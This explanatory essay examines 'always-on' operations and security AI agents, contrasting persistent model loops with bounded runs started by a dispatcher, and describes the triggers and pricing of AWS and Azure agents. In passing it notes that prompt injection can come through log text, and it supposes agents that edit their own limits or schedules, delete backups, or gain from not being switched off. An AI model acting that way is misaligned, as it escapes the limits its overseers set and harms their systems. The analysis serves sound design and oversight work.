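# Always-on background AI agents in operations and security work, 2024 to 2026

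## On-call and security work, and what an AI agent does in it

An operations agent is software that uses a large language model to investigate, repair or look after live computer systems. A security operations agent sorts and investigates security alerts and, in some products, responds to them. Cloud providers and security companies now sell both, often under the label "always-on". AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, introduced its DevOps Agent as an "always-on, autonomous on-call engineer".

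An "always-on" agent may be a language model that works without pause on a task that has no end, or it may be ordinary software that keeps watch and starts the model for a limited piece of work whenever something happens. The difference affects what the agent costs to run and how people can tell whether it has done its job. Judging the difference takes some knowledge of on-call and security work, which is much older than the agents, and of the automation that already did part of it.

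### On-call work

A company that runs an online shop constantly collects measurements of it, which engineers call telemetry. Metrics are numbers recorded over time, such as requests per second; logs are lines of text that a program writes about each event; and a trace follows a single request through every program that handled it. Nobody sits and watches all this. Google's teams, for example, avoid any arrangement in which a person has to watch a screen for trouble, according to the chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems* in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016). The book describes how Google runs its services, and its title is also the name of the job, usually shortened to SRE.

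Monitoring software applies simple rules instead, sending an alert when a measurement crosses a limit. Google advises teams that can track only four measurements to choose latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors and saturation (how full the system is). If the problem can wait, the alert becomes a ticket in a queue that somebody works through in office hours; otherwise it becomes a page, a message that interrupts a particular person at any hour.

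That person is the on-call engineer, who has agreed to be reachable for a set period. Google's *On-Call* gives examples of realistic response times: five minutes for a network outage that costs revenue and thirty for a stuck system that processes customer orders. Failing backups of a database whose service has not launched need only a ticket. Response times can be this short because a service that aims to be available 99.98% of the time may be down for only about 26 minutes a quarter. An engineer who needs five minutes to reach a laptop uses almost a fifth of that time.

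Most alerts at Google have a runbook (Google calls it a "playbook"), a page that explains how serious the alert is, what to check and which actions may help. If the runbook does not help, the engineer can escalate, which means handing the problem to another person or team. Engineers work in shifts so that the service is covered around the clock. They start each shift with the previous engineer's handoff note and end it by writing a new one, which tells the next engineer what they learned.

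An incident is a period in which a service breaks, or risks breaking, the promises made to its users. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on automating this work, gives an example. A new release of a payment service keeps data in a cache that has no size limit. Memory fills up, and the program repeatedly pauses to clear it. Payments slow down, so the checkout page retries them, and the retries add traffic that slows everything further, until latency exceeds the company's own limit. The alert reports the latency, a symptom several steps removed from the release that caused it.

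Restarting the payment program would help for a while, but going back to the previous release would remove the cause. Engineers put mitigation, which means stopping the harm, before finding the root cause. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers in a major outage to ignore the instinct to look for the cause at once, and first divert traffic to a healthy site or switch off part of the system. It compares them to pilots, who learn to fly the aeroplane first and troubleshoot second.

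Definitions of "root cause" vary. Google defines it as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the same event will not happen again in the same way. Zhao and colleagues define it as the earliest condition in the chain of causes on which an operator could have acted. Both definitions allow several root causes for one incident, and where the chain starts depends partly on how far back the investigator went. This makes it awkward to mark an agent's diagnosis right or wrong.

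An incident is followed by a review, or postmortem, which Google starts writing as soon as the incident is over. The review is blameless and is meant to record how the incident unfolded and what could go better next time, including detection and communication.

The weak point of the arrangement is the volume of alerts. Google's Bigtable team, which ran a large storage system, once had so many alerts that it spent much of its time looking for the few that mattered and often missed problems that affected users. The team turned off email alerts entirely and temporarily relaxed its performance target, which gave the engineers time to fix the underlying faults.

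### Security operations

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for signs of intrusion. It also works from telemetry, such as sign-in records, lists of the programs that start on each laptop, network connections and incoming email. Detection rules run over these records. One rule might match when the same account signs in from two distant countries within an hour. Each match adds an alert to a queue that analysts work through.

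Their first task is triage, which means deciding whether an alert is a false alarm and, if not, how urgent it is. The sign-in alert often has an innocent explanation, such as the employee's connection running through a company server abroad. To check, the analyst looks up who owns the network address, whether the employee has used that device before, and what the account did next. If the account began forwarding mail to an outside address, the analyst escalates to a more experienced colleague or moves to containment, which means stopping the intruder from getting further by disabling the account or cutting a laptop off from the network.

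Containment is the security counterpart of mitigation in operations, and it too comes before the full explanation. But wrongly disabling an account keeps an innocent person from working, and acting too hastily can warn a real intruder who still has another way in. The bigger difference is that an intruder, unlike a software fault, usually tries to look harmless. In a revised guide published in April 2025, the US standards agency NIST (2025) argued that incident response belongs across all of an organisation's operations. That seems right, since a flood of hostile traffic and a bad release can raise the same alert.

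### Automation before language models

Much of this work was automated before anyone connected a language model to it. Google describes the usual path using database failover, the switch from one main copy of a database to another when a machine or site has trouble. At first an engineer does it by hand. Next, one engineer keeps a script for it in a home directory, and then the team adds the database to a general script that everybody uses. Later the database comes with its own script, and finally it detects the problem and switches over with no human action.

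Automation can greatly reduce on-call work. Manual failover of the database behind Google's advertising business took 30 to 90 minutes. In 2009 Google finished Decider, a program that completed 95% of failovers in under 30 seconds, and the failure of a single database task no longer woke anyone.

Scripts fail in situations their authors did not foresee. In another Google case, engineers had set up a storage cluster so that the first disk of each machine stayed unused. A year later, a different script, written on the assumption that an unused first disk meant an empty machine, ran as written and wiped the entire cluster at once. Copies elsewhere saved the data.

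Security teams also have playbooks, but theirs are usually automated workflows, whereas Google's is a text for a person to read. For example, when a user reports a suspicious email, the workflow extracts the links, compares them with lists of known malicious sites, removes matching messages from every mailbox and opens a ticket. Some workflows contain branches, but a person defined each branch in advance.

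A third kind of automation never finishes. Kubernetes, an open-source system that companies use to run programs across many machines, depends on controllers. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares a controller to a thermostat. The owner sets a temperature, the desired state, and the thermostat turns the heating on or off to bring the actual temperature, the current state, closer to it. A controller likewise repeatedly compares what the operators asked for with what is running. If they asked for five copies of a program and one crashes, a controller starts another. *Controllers* calls this a "non-terminating loop" and says a cluster of machines may never reach a stable state, because the loops keep correcting whatever changes.

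Operations software ran in endless loops before language models, and the people building agents do not intend to replace those loops everywhere. In *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser set out a principle for Google that work classic systems already automate successfully can stay with them. Google's older rule for pages is similar in saying that a page that merits only a robotic response should not be a page. At least in theory, this leaves the on-call engineer with unfamiliar problems that nobody could write a script for, and the new agents are meant to work on these.

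### The loop of model, tool call and result

A language model only turns text into more text, so it cannot look at a server by itself. To make an agent, developers put ordinary software around the model that sends it a description of the task, the alert, and a list of tools it may use. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "fetch the error logs of the checkout service from 14:00 to 14:20". The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for its next reply. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

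In the payment incident, a run (one execution of the agent, from the event that starts it to the point where it stops) could go as follows. An alert reports slow checkouts. The agent requests traces, which show that most of the time is spent on calls to the payment service. It then requests that service's metrics, which show rising memory use and long pauses. It checks the deployment records and finds a release shortly before the rise, and the code change in that release contains a cache with no size limit. If the traces had pointed to the database, the agent would have made different queries from then on.

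This is why investigation suits the loop. Google's troubleshooting chapter, written for human engineers, describes the method as repeatedly forming and testing hypotheses. For example, an application may be unable to reach its database because the network has failed or because the database is refusing connections. A successful ping (a small message that asks a machine to reply) can rule out the first cause, and a successful login with the application's own credentials can rule out the second. The results determine what to test next, but they can mislead. A firewall may block a ping from the engineer's workstation while letting the application through.

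Zhao and colleagues write the agent's decision at step t as a formula:

dₜ ~ π(Bₜ, O₀…ₜ, Gₜ, Kₜ, T, P)

Here π is the rule the agent uses to choose its next step, d. It depends on the possible causes not yet ruled out (B), everything observed since the start (O), the map of which services depend on which (G), stored knowledge such as runbooks and past incidents (K), the available tools (T), and the policies and permissions in force (P). The step d can be a query, a test, an action, an escalation or a stop. Any action must belong to the set the agent may take without a new human decision. More evidence cannot enlarge that set, even if it makes the agent's diagnosis more certain.

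The sign ~ means that the decision is drawn from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same alert may take different routes, unlike runs of a script. An agent can also ask a new question after seeing a result, whereas the fixed pipelines of earlier research passed every incident through the same steps. This ability also separates an agent from an assistant, or copilot, which summarises evidence and makes recommendations while a person picks the evidence and carries out every action.

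The loop has built-in limits. An agent cannot recover an unrecorded measurement by reasoning, so it should ask for more data or say that the remaining explanations fit equally well. A fluent explanation may be wrong, and an early plausible one can steer all later queries. Some tests change the system being tested, as when more detailed logging makes a slow service slower. Security work also carries the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text, say in a log entry, that the model treats as an instruction. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, lists this among the risks at Google.

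Zhao and colleagues find that using language models to detect anomalies directly in logs or metrics brings mixed gains at a high cost, and they prefer small specialised models for continuous scoring. In the designs they favour, the language model writes detection rules or narrows down the evidence for cheaper detectors, interprets the alerts and chooses the next analysis. This is a fairly strong reason to expect cheap software to do the constant monitoring and the expensive model to come in afterwards.

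### Goals that end and goals that do not

Writers on software agents distinguish achievement goals from maintenance goals. An achievement goal is to reach some state, such as getting checkout latency back under its limit after the faulty release, and the task ends when that state is reached. A maintenance goal is to keep something true, such as keeping checkout latency under its limit, and it has no natural end. A security operations center (SOC) has both. Deciding whether one suspicious sign-in was an intrusion is an achievement goal, while keeping intruders out is a maintenance goal.

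A maintenance goal does not require an agent that never stops. An on-call rota keeps a service running through a succession of shifts, each of which ends. Kubernetes does something similar in software. A Kubernetes Job is a task that runs and then stops, while the controller that manages Jobs runs continuously, starting new ones and marking them finished. An "always-on" agent could have the same structure, with a simple loop running continuously and the language model working only inside the tasks. An advertisement for such an agent would read the same as one for an agent whose model never stops.

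### From assistants to agents, 2024 to 2026

Microsoft released Copilot for Security, its assistant for security analysts, to all customers in April 2024. AWS opened a public preview of its DevOps Agent in December 2025. Microsoft announced the general release of Azure SRE Agent in March 2026, after a preview.

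## The difference between a persistent loop and a bounded run

A persistent loop is an agent whose model keeps choosing its next step and whose task has no finished state. A bounded run starts with an event, works towards a stopping condition and cannot exceed a limit on time, steps or cost. In pseudocode, a persistent loop takes a few lines:

```
context = [standing instruction, tools]
loop forever:
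    step    = model(context)
    result  = carry_out(step)        # a tool call, or "wait 60 seconds"
    context = condense(context + step + result)
```

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the history of an agent that never stops would eventually exceed that limit. The `condense` step therefore shortens the history repeatedly, for instance by replacing old steps with a summary.

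A bounded run needs a dispatcher, which never stops, and an agent, which does:

```
dispatcher:                          # no model in here
    loop forever:
        event = wait_for_event()
        start run(event, max_steps = 40, max_minutes = 20)

run(event, max_steps, max_minutes):
    context = [task for this event, tools]
    until max_steps or max_minutes is reached:
        step = model(context)
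        if step is a final answer: return it
        context = context + step + carry_out(step)
    page a person
```

Both programs contain an endless loop, but only the persistent loop has the model inside it. The dispatcher's endless loop just runs ordinary code that waits, which uses almost no resources. Its model works inside a smaller loop that can repeat at most 40 times. Nothing in a persistent loop's own program ends it, though an operator can switch it off or its machine can crash.

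The code around the model should enforce the limit, because a model told in its prompt to stop after 40 steps may miscount or ignore the instruction. The limit must also cover every route by which the model's output comes back to it as input. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a paper on agents that loop forever by mistake, calls this route the feedback path. Every agent loops, so the paper looks for feedback paths that have no limit. For example, if two agents can hand a task to each other and each hand-over resets the step count to zero, the pair can keep running forever even though each agent stays within its 40 steps.

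### Five tests

Products seldom match either program exactly, so it helps to ask five questions about them.

| Question | Persistent loop | Bounded run |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the model? | A person, once | An alert, ticket, schedule, web request or person, every time |
| What ends it? | Only an interruption from outside | A final answer, or a limit in the code |
| What survives the end? | It has no end, and its condensed history stays with it | Nothing, unless the developer adds notes for later runs |
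| Who keeps watch in between? | The model | Monitoring rules and the dispatcher |
| Can the agent change its own triggers, memory or limits? | It chooses when to look next and has no limits to change | No, in the strict form |

Cost depends most directly on whether a model or a rule-based dispatcher monitors the system. Checking with a model once a minute requires 1,440 model calls a day even if nothing goes wrong, while a dispatcher makes none until a rule matches. But a rule matches only what its author anticipated, and a model might detect a problem that no rule covers.

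An agent that can edit its own triggers, memory or limits can change the answers to all the other questions. For example, it can turn a bounded run into a persistent loop by editing its schedule or raising its step limit, without anyone changing the code. Zhao and colleagues call for a budget and a stop rule even for agents that can only read, and for a kill switch on agents that carry out pre-approved changes on their own. Any of these controls offers little protection if the agent can edit it.

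### How agent programmers defined the two kinds of goal

Programmers of software agents worked on this distinction long before language models. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) expresses it in temporal logic, with an achievement goal written as ◇φ, meaning that φ holds at some time, and a maintenance goal as □φ, meaning that φ holds at all times.

They also defined when an agent may give up a goal. An achievement goal has a success condition and a failure condition, and the agent drops the goal as soon as it believes that either holds. Their basic maintenance goal has no such rule. The agent suspends the goal while φ holds and activates it again when φ fails.

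The full maintenance goal □φ is hard to program, because the agent would have to prevent φ from ever failing, sometimes by refraining from an action. So they programmed a weaker one, the reactive maintenance goal:

□(¬φ → ◇φ)

Under the reactive formula, whenever a condition φ fails, it holds again at some later time. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) gives the example of a Mars robot that must keep its fuel above a threshold. A reactive robot refuels after the level has dropped too low, while a proactive one acts beforehand to avoid the drop. The reactive formula sets no deadline, so a robot that stayed below its threshold for a month and then refuelled would satisfy it.

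A maintenance goal can also have an end. The formula φ U ψ means that φ holds until ψ becomes true, as in keeping an old server running until its replacement arrives.

*On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2010) separates a maintenance goal into a monitor and the goals it starts. (BDI agents are programs built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.) The monitor starts a recovery goal if a condition fails, or a preventive goal if the condition is predicted to fail. Both must be achievement goals. In one example, a robot searching for air crash survivors must also keep itself charged. With 30 minutes of battery left and at least 15 minutes of travel to the search area, it recharges and then resumes the search. Each recharge ends, but the robot must still stay charged afterward. A dispatcher with bounded runs has the same structure, with plain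 code as the monitor and a run for each recovery goal.

### A disk that fills up

A faulty program might write 2 GB of logs a minute to a server's 1,000 GB disk. A persistent loop could have the instruction "keep usage under 80%", while a dispatcher could have the rule "when usage passes 90%, bring it under 80% or page a person within 20 minutes".

The persistent loop checks disk usage once a minute. It deletes old logs as usage nears 800 GB, and deletes more when the disk fills again. The strongest argument for this design is that the loop's history includes the earlier clean-ups, so the model may well infer that some program is writing too much and look for it.

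Suppose the clean-up fails. The agent deletes a 200 GB log file, but the faulty program still has the file open, so the operating system does not release the space. Usage passes 80%, and the disk will be full 100 minutes later. The instruction still applies, so the model keeps choosing steps. It could sensibly stop the faulty program, but it could also lower usage by deleting the backups. The instruction has no condition for giving up, so the agent calls a person only if the model happens to choose that step. A developer can add "and page someone if you cannot", but must then define "cannot", which means writing a stopping condition.

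The dispatcher does nothing until usage reaches 900 GB, and then it starts a run. If the run deletes 200 GB of old logs in six minutes, the disk then holds 712 GB, and the run ends because it has met its goal. The faulty program is still writing 2 GB a minute, so usage reaches 900 GB again 94 minutes later and the dispatcher starts another run. In a day, the faulty program writes 2,880 GB and the dispatcher starts about 14 runs, all of them successful. Each run starts with a blank history, so the agent can't tell that the problem keeps recurring. The simplest fix is a counter in the dispatcher that pages a person instead of starting a fourth run within a day. In this example, the page would go out five hours after the first alert.

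If the clean-up fails, the run reaches its 20-minute limit with 940 GB on the disk. The code then pages a person, who has 30 minutes before the disk is full. The limit therefore determines how much time the person has, and 20 minutes suits only one rate of filling. If the program wrote 10 GB a minute, the last 100 GB would fill in ten minutes, before the run reached its limit.

The details of the trigger rule matter too. If the dispatcher reacts only when usage crosses 90%, a person who sleeps through the page gets no further help, because usage is already above that line. If it reacts whenever usage is above 90%, it starts a second run as soon as the first fails, and that run may repeat the same useless clean-up. The gap between starting at 90% and stopping at 80% prevents immediate restarts. If both numbers were 80%, a run that stopped at 799 GB would be followed by another 30 seconds later.

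In the notation of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, each run has an achievement goal, with "usage is under 80%" as its success condition and "20 minutes have passed" as its failure condition. The dispatcher and its runs together serve another goal:

□(usage > 90% → ◇ within 20 minutes (usage < 80% or a page to a person))

That goal has no end, and no single run has it.

### Cases that are harder to place

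Suppose a schedule starts a run every minute and gives it 50 seconds. The model then works almost all the time, and the bill may match that of a persistent loop. These are still bounded runs if each begins with a blank history, because a wrong guess at 14:05 can affect the run at 14:06 only through changes to the server. If each run leaves a summary for the next, most of the difference disappears, because the `condense` step in a persistent loop does the same thing. The remaining difference is that ordinary code decides when the model starts and how long it runs.

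Runs can also overlap. With an alert every minute and a limit of 20 minutes, up to 20 runs may be active at once, and there may never be a moment without one, though each run still ends on time. Overlapping runs can interfere with each other. For example, one run may delete the logs that another is reading to find the cause. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues discuss agents that check whether a goal is compatible with those already active before activating it, because plans can compete for resources or undo each other's results. A dispatcher can do a crude version of this by allowing only one run per disk at a time.

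A run that schedules its own successor is effectively a persistent loop. For example, each run might be limited to 40 steps and finish by asking the dispatcher to start another in ten minutes. The chain ends only if some run leaves out that request, so whether the work stops depends on the model's output, and the total number of steps has no limit. An expiry date that the agent cannot edit would make the chain bounded again. A heartbeat, a timer that wakes an agent at intervals to check whether there is anything to do, differs from such a chain because the timer keeps firing regardless of the model's output.

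A run can last for days and still be bounded. An agent copying a large database to new machines might take three days, but the task has a finished state (every table copied and checked) and can have a limit of, say, 96 hours. A run this long does share some weaknesses with a persistent loop. The software has to condense its history, and a permission given on Monday may be out of date by Thursday. A limit can also be so high that it never takes effect, and a run capped at a million steps is unbounded in practice.

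### Whether a chain of runs amounts to one agent

The dispatcher in the disk example can keep a server usable for years through runs that last minutes. Whether the dispatcher contains an agent with an open-ended goal is a version of an older dispute about advanced AI. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services. The LessWrong forum's entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. The alternative is a single agent that pursues an open-ended goal over unbounded time.

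Drexler cared about the difference because staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any long-term goal. By this reasoning, an agent that had to keep a disk under 80% forever would do better if nobody could switch it off, while a run that ends after 20 minutes would gain nothing from that protection.

1. Every run has a goal that it either reaches or gives up within its limits.
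2. Nothing that happens after the run counts towards that goal, so plans that reach further would only waste its budget.
3. The part of the system that lasts, the dispatcher, is fixed code that does no planning.
4. A system made up of agents need not itself be an agent with a goal.

It would follow that no agent in the chain has an open-ended goal, even though the chain serves one.

A developer can check the premise about limits by reading the configuration, but the premise about later effects is harder to check. Drexler gives the example of Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, however much intelligence goes into the translation. Yet he also recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could serve the narrow goal of playing the best possible game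 of chess. A penalty on resource use and side effects excludes such plans. Without one, a run meant to get a disk under 80% in five minutes could delete the backups. The premise also assumes that the model pursues only the task in its prompt, which no budget setting can guarantee.

On the premise about systems of agents, Drexler notes that there is no standard way to combine several agents' preferences into one, and that agents can compete with and criticise each other. This applies better to a market of different services than to a chain of runs that use the same model and prompt, and so have little basis for disagreement.

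Van Riemsdijk and colleagues' account of goals would treat the dispatcher and its runs as one agent with a reactive maintenance goal, suspended while the disk has room and active during a run. That description and the conclusion here can both be correct, because they draw the boundary of the agent in different places. The system does have an open-ended goal, but the goal is held in a line of code that compares disk usage with 90%, and that line cannot plan to protect itself. The argument therefore depends mostly on the dispatcher staying that simple and the runs staying separate.

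Shared memory blurs the difference between a persistent loop and a bounded run. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an always-on agent as one that keeps its identity across restarts, maintains lasting records that it can change, and uses those records in later actions. An agent that runs once a day can qualify, while one that runs continuously but resets between requests does not. By this definition, disk runs that read and write shared notes are one always-on agent, even though every run stops.

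For example, a run on Monday might note that nobody uses an export folder and that deleting it would free 150 GB. On Wednesday a team starts using the folder, and on Friday another run reads the note and deletes the folder. Monday's note was true when the agent wrote it, and Friday's run followed its notes, so a reviewer looking at either run alone might find little to object to. Ding and colleagues describe the general problem as old records steering new actions without anyone re-examining the records' authority or freshness. Research on undoing the damage is limited, with only 27 of the 435 works including a way to roll back.

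One reply, that notes carry information and not goals, holds for notes that record facts but not for open tasks. On-call engineers read each other's handoff notes, and nobody mistakes two engineers on successive shifts for one person. Drexler adds that computers can cleanly separate doing a task from accumulating knowledge, so a developer could, for example, let runs use only notes that a person has reviewed. But if a run leaves the note "keep asking for a bigger disk until someone agrees", the next run takes on a goal that no alert gave it, and the goal no longer ends with the run.

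Self-written schedules weaken the argument more. If the runs write the schedule, the dispatcher is no longer fixed code, and planning past the end of a run no longer wastes the budget, because the agent can schedule a later run to continue the plan. A defender could answer that scheduling is also a bounded task, since Drexler counts monitoring, supplying resources and upgrading among the jobs bounded services can do. A run could propose a schedule, and a person could approve it with an expiry date.

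Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that this works in general. He thought a service that directs other services through a complex plan would probably need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor the plan. If that service were itself a set of bounded services, the question would be how well the set competes with a unified agent. Ngo expected it to compete badly, because many complex tasks do not split into separate parts. His example was the essay he was writing, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. Planning a company's storage for the next two years might also be hard to split, unlike cleaning a disk, and a developer would then have a reason to prefer one long-lived agent. Ngo also expected pressure for efficiency to push people out of the loop, which would remove the approval that the defender relies on.

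Near-continuous triggering is the weakest of the three objections if it means only that alerts arrive every few seconds. The model then works all day, but each run still starts afresh and ends. The objection is more serious if the runs cause the alerts. Suppose the clean-up restarts the program that writes the logs, and the restart sets off an alert that starts another run, which restarts the program again. This chain can go on indefinitely even if the runs share no notes, write no schedules and stay within their limits, because each run triggers the next through the server. Drexler expected perverse interactions among services to be routine, and he conceded that there is no bright line between agents and non-agents. But nothing in this chain plans ahead, so it does not refute the claim that no agent in it has an open-ended goal. The counter that pages a person instead of starting a fourth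 run in a day would stop the chain, provided the agent cannot reset the counter.

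## What "always-on" means in deployed infrastructure agents

When AWS (2026) announced the general release of its DevOps Agent on 31 March, it called the product an "always-available operations teammate". According to its pricing page, AWS does not charge while the agent is idle or waiting for work. This suggests that the service is always available but the model runs only some of the time. The product documentation and one Amazon team's account of its own agent give enough detail to check this.

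### How an AWS investigation starts

The DevOps Agent works inside an Agent Space, where the customer sets which accounts, monitoring tools and code repositories it may access. *Autonomous incident response*, a chapter of AWS's product guide, describes three ways to start an investigation. A ticketing system such as ServiceNow can start one from a support ticket. Other software can start one by sending a message to a web address called a webhook. AWS's examples are a ticket in PagerDuty, which pages on-call engineers, and an alarm in Grafana, a monitoring tool. A person can also start one by describing the problem in the agent's web app.

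Before investigating an incident that arrived automatically, the agent triages it by comparing its components, region and timing with those of investigations already under way, usually over the last 20 minutes. An unrelated incident gets its own investigation. If the incident seems related, the agent links it to the existing investigation and sends that investigation a message about it. In the payment example, the alerts about slow checkouts and the payment service's memory should end up in the same investigation.

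The dispatcher in the disk example didn't use a model, but AWS's does, since AWS describes the comparison as "AI-powered". Linking alerts saves duplicate work when one fault sets off many of them. But if the agent wrongly links two separate faults, the second isn't investigated separately until somebody unlinks it. AWS sends its reasons for each link to the ticket and the team's Slack channel, so a person who is awake can catch the mistake. Since May 2026, customers have also been able to write "skip skills", instructions about which incidents the agent should ignore, according to the product's change log, *What's new*.

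In none of these routes does the agent itself notice that something is wrong. AWS quotes an engineer at United Airlines, which has about 38,000 copies of a monitoring program from Dynatrace. Dynatrace detects the problem and identifies the layer of the application responsible, and then the agent investigates. Zenchef, which makes restaurant software, had a fault that affected a partner company while its engineers were busy with a hackathon, and its monitoring showed nothing significant. The team gave the problem to the agent by hand. By AWS's account, the agent traced it in 20 to 30 minutes to a new release that could not handle an unfamiliar value in the database. AWS presents this as a success, and it may well be one, but the always-on agent did nothing until a person started it, because no rule had matched.

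### CloudWatch alarms

The guide's examples of automatic starts do not include CloudWatch, Amazon's own monitoring service. CloudWatch appears only under manual starts, where a person can choose "Latest alarm" as a starting point. CloudKeeper, a cloud services company that tried the agent during its preview, reported that a CloudWatch alarm could not start an investigation directly, and its staff started every one by hand. CloudKeeper interpreted the restriction as a deliberate choice that kept people accountable.

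There still seems to be no direct connection between CloudWatch alarms and AWS DevOps Agent, but customers can build an indirect one fairly easily. In the setup described in an AWS blog post, the alarm goes to EventBridge, a service that passes events between programs. EventBridge then triggers a short program on Lambda, which runs programs on demand, and that program sends the alarm's details to the agent through a webhook. *Automating AWS DevOps Agent investigation from Incident Detection and Response alarms*, a guide on Amazon's question-and-answer site, AWS re:Post, describes a program that creates the investigation through AWS's programming interface instead. *How do I automatically trigger AWS DevOps Agent investigations from CloudWatch alarms*, also on re:Post, extends the method to other events, such as an unauthorised request. AWS's change log from May to the end of October 2026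 contains no simpler route.

A CloudWatch alarm can start an investigation without anyone prompting it, provided the customer has set up a relay. CloudKeeper was right that the alarm can't do this directly, but its description of investigations as "explicitly human-initiated" fits only its use of the preview, not the current product. Customers of some rival monitoring companies have less to build. AWS's *Invoking DevOps Agent through Webhook* explains that AWS generates a webhook for customers when they connect Datadog, Dynatrace, Splunk or New Relic.

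If the relay program crashes or uses an outdated secret key, no investigation starts, and the agent can't distinguish this failure from a period with nothing to investigate. The customer therefore needs a separate alarm that pages a person when the relay fails.

AWS has published a design in which ordinary software controls even more of the process. It handles notices from AWS Health, the service that tells customers about problems and planned changes on Amazon's side. EventBridge picks up each notice and starts a workflow written in advance. The workflow calls the agent as one of its steps, pauses while the agent investigates, and resumes when the findings come back. AWS says each notice took 2 to 10 minutes in its own tests, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for an engineer.

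### What AWS's agent does between incidents

Some work continues between incidents. AWS says that the agent "continuously learns your environment" and keeps an updated map, called the topology, of the customer's resources and how they depend on each other. Since May 2026 the map has refreshed automatically for Agent Spaces in active use. A separate "learning agent" does this work and also produces memories about particular alarms. In October 2026 AWS added a page for the learning agent with tabs for its history and triggers, which suggests that it works in separate, triggered runs rather than one long run.

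The AWS console displays System Learning Hours, but AWS does not charge customers for them, according to AWS re:Post's *Forecasting AWS DevOps Agent costs for your organization*. A model may therefore have run during a quiet week even if the bill for that week is zero.

AWS does charge for two kinds of work outside incidents. Prevention evaluations look for patterns across past incidents and recommend improvements, and they run on a schedule or on demand, according to the blog post *AWS DevOps Agent cost question*. Custom agents, which AWS added in June 2026, follow instructions that the customer writes. At first they could run on a schedule, and since September a webhook message that passes a filter can also start them. One of AWS's examples is an agent that reads the past 24 hours of logs and flags anything unusual.

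That example covers part of the gap Zenchef ran into, because a model reading the logs might spot a problem that no rule covers. But if a fault begins just after the nightly run, the agent won't check for it for almost a day. Running the agent every hour would shorten the delay but multiply the price by 24.

### What carries over in AWS's agent

The clean-up runs in the disk example had no record that the problem kept coming back. AWS has built a memory store for this case. Since 19 June 2026, every Agent Space has by default recorded the recurring causes behind each alarm or metric. Starting a run with the note "the last six alerts came from the same faulty program" can lead the agent to check the program before it deletes more logs.

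From September the agent also records a "reflection" when a person corrects a past investigation, so later investigations of the same alarm can avoid the mistake. Customers can create their own memory stores as well. A custom agent reads and writes only the stores the customer attaches to it, which limits how far a bad note can spread.

Since 31 August, a person can resume a completed investigation by sending it a message, and the investigation keeps all its earlier context. The new work still has a clear start because a person asks for it.

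The DevOps Agent is always-on by Ding and colleagues' definition, which is based on lasting records that shape later actions. AWS uses the term in its advertising to mean that an investigation can start at any hour. Both uses are accurate, but neither means that a model is running all the time.

### Paying by the second

AWS charges $0.0083 for each second that the agent works, or $29.88 an hour. In its smallest pricing example, a team has ten eight-minute investigations a month, for $39.84. In the largest, an organisation with ten Agent Spaces has 500 eight-minute incident investigations and 40 fifteen-minute prevention evaluations a month, for $2,290.80. That is about 77 hours of work out of the 7,200 hours that ten Agent Spaces exist in a 30-day month, so even this large customer's agents work about 1% of the time. AWS does not claim that the examples reflect measured usage, but they indicate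 how it expects people to use the product.

The pricing allows an agent to work through the whole month without a pause, which would cost about $21,500. AWS re:Post's *Setting up real time budget alerts for AWS DevOps Agent usage* confirms that AWS bills custom agents at the same rate, so a 15-minute nightly run costs about $224 a month. Searches of the customer's logs cost extra, and AWS bills them through the service that holds the logs.

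### Azure SRE Agent and its fixed fee

Microsoft sells a similar agent and uses the term "always-on" in its billing. The agent's triggers resemble those of Amazon's. Customers write incident response plans that filter alerts from Azure Monitor, Microsoft's monitoring service, by severity, service or keyword, and the agent investigates only the incidents that match. Customers can also schedule tasks, start work through other automated triggers, or ask the agent a question in a chat. The agent can evidently also check continuously, but *Pricing and Billing*, a page of its documentation, advises customers to schedule tasks daily or weekly "instead of polling continuously" to save money.

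The bill has two parts, both in Azure Agent Units (AAUs). The "always-on flow" costs 4 AAUs for every hour that the agent exists. The "active flow" depends on how much text the model reads and writes, measured in tokens, which are fragments of words. Microsoft's example of an incident investigation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models on offer, works out like this:

| Tokens | Number | AAUs per million | AAUs |
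|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 200,000 | 100 | 20.0 |
| Output | 15,000 | 500 | 7.5 |
| Read from cache | 150,000 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Written to cache | 50,000 | 125 | 6.25 |
| Total | | | about 35.3 |

The cache holds text that the model has already processed, which makes it cheaper to read again. The always-on fee over a 30-day month, and the number of such investigations it would buy, are then:

4 × 24 × 30 = 2,880 AAUs

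2,880 ÷ 35.3 ≈ 82 investigations

Microsoft's cost estimate assumes $0.10 per AAU, which makes the fixed fee $288 a month and one investigation on Claude about $3.53. Microsoft estimates that the same investigation would use 11.7 AAUs with OpenAI's cheaper GPT 5.3 Codex, so the fixed fee would buy about 246 investigations. A team running ten investigations a month on Claude would spend 89% of its bill on the fixed fee. Amazon's price for its own example of ten investigations is $39.84. The companies may have had quite different incidents in mind, so these figures are weak evidence of which agent is cheaper per investigation. For a team with few incidents, though, the difference in price comes almost entirely from Microsoft's fixed fee.

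Microsoft is less clear about what that fee covers. On its pricing page, *Azure SRE Agent overview*, it writes that always-on flow means the agent "continuously monitors and learns in the background". In the documentation, it writes that always-on flow "does not mean the agent is actively processing work" and calls it the cost of keeping the agent provisioned and available. A customer who read only the pricing page could reasonably believe that a model monitors the system all day.

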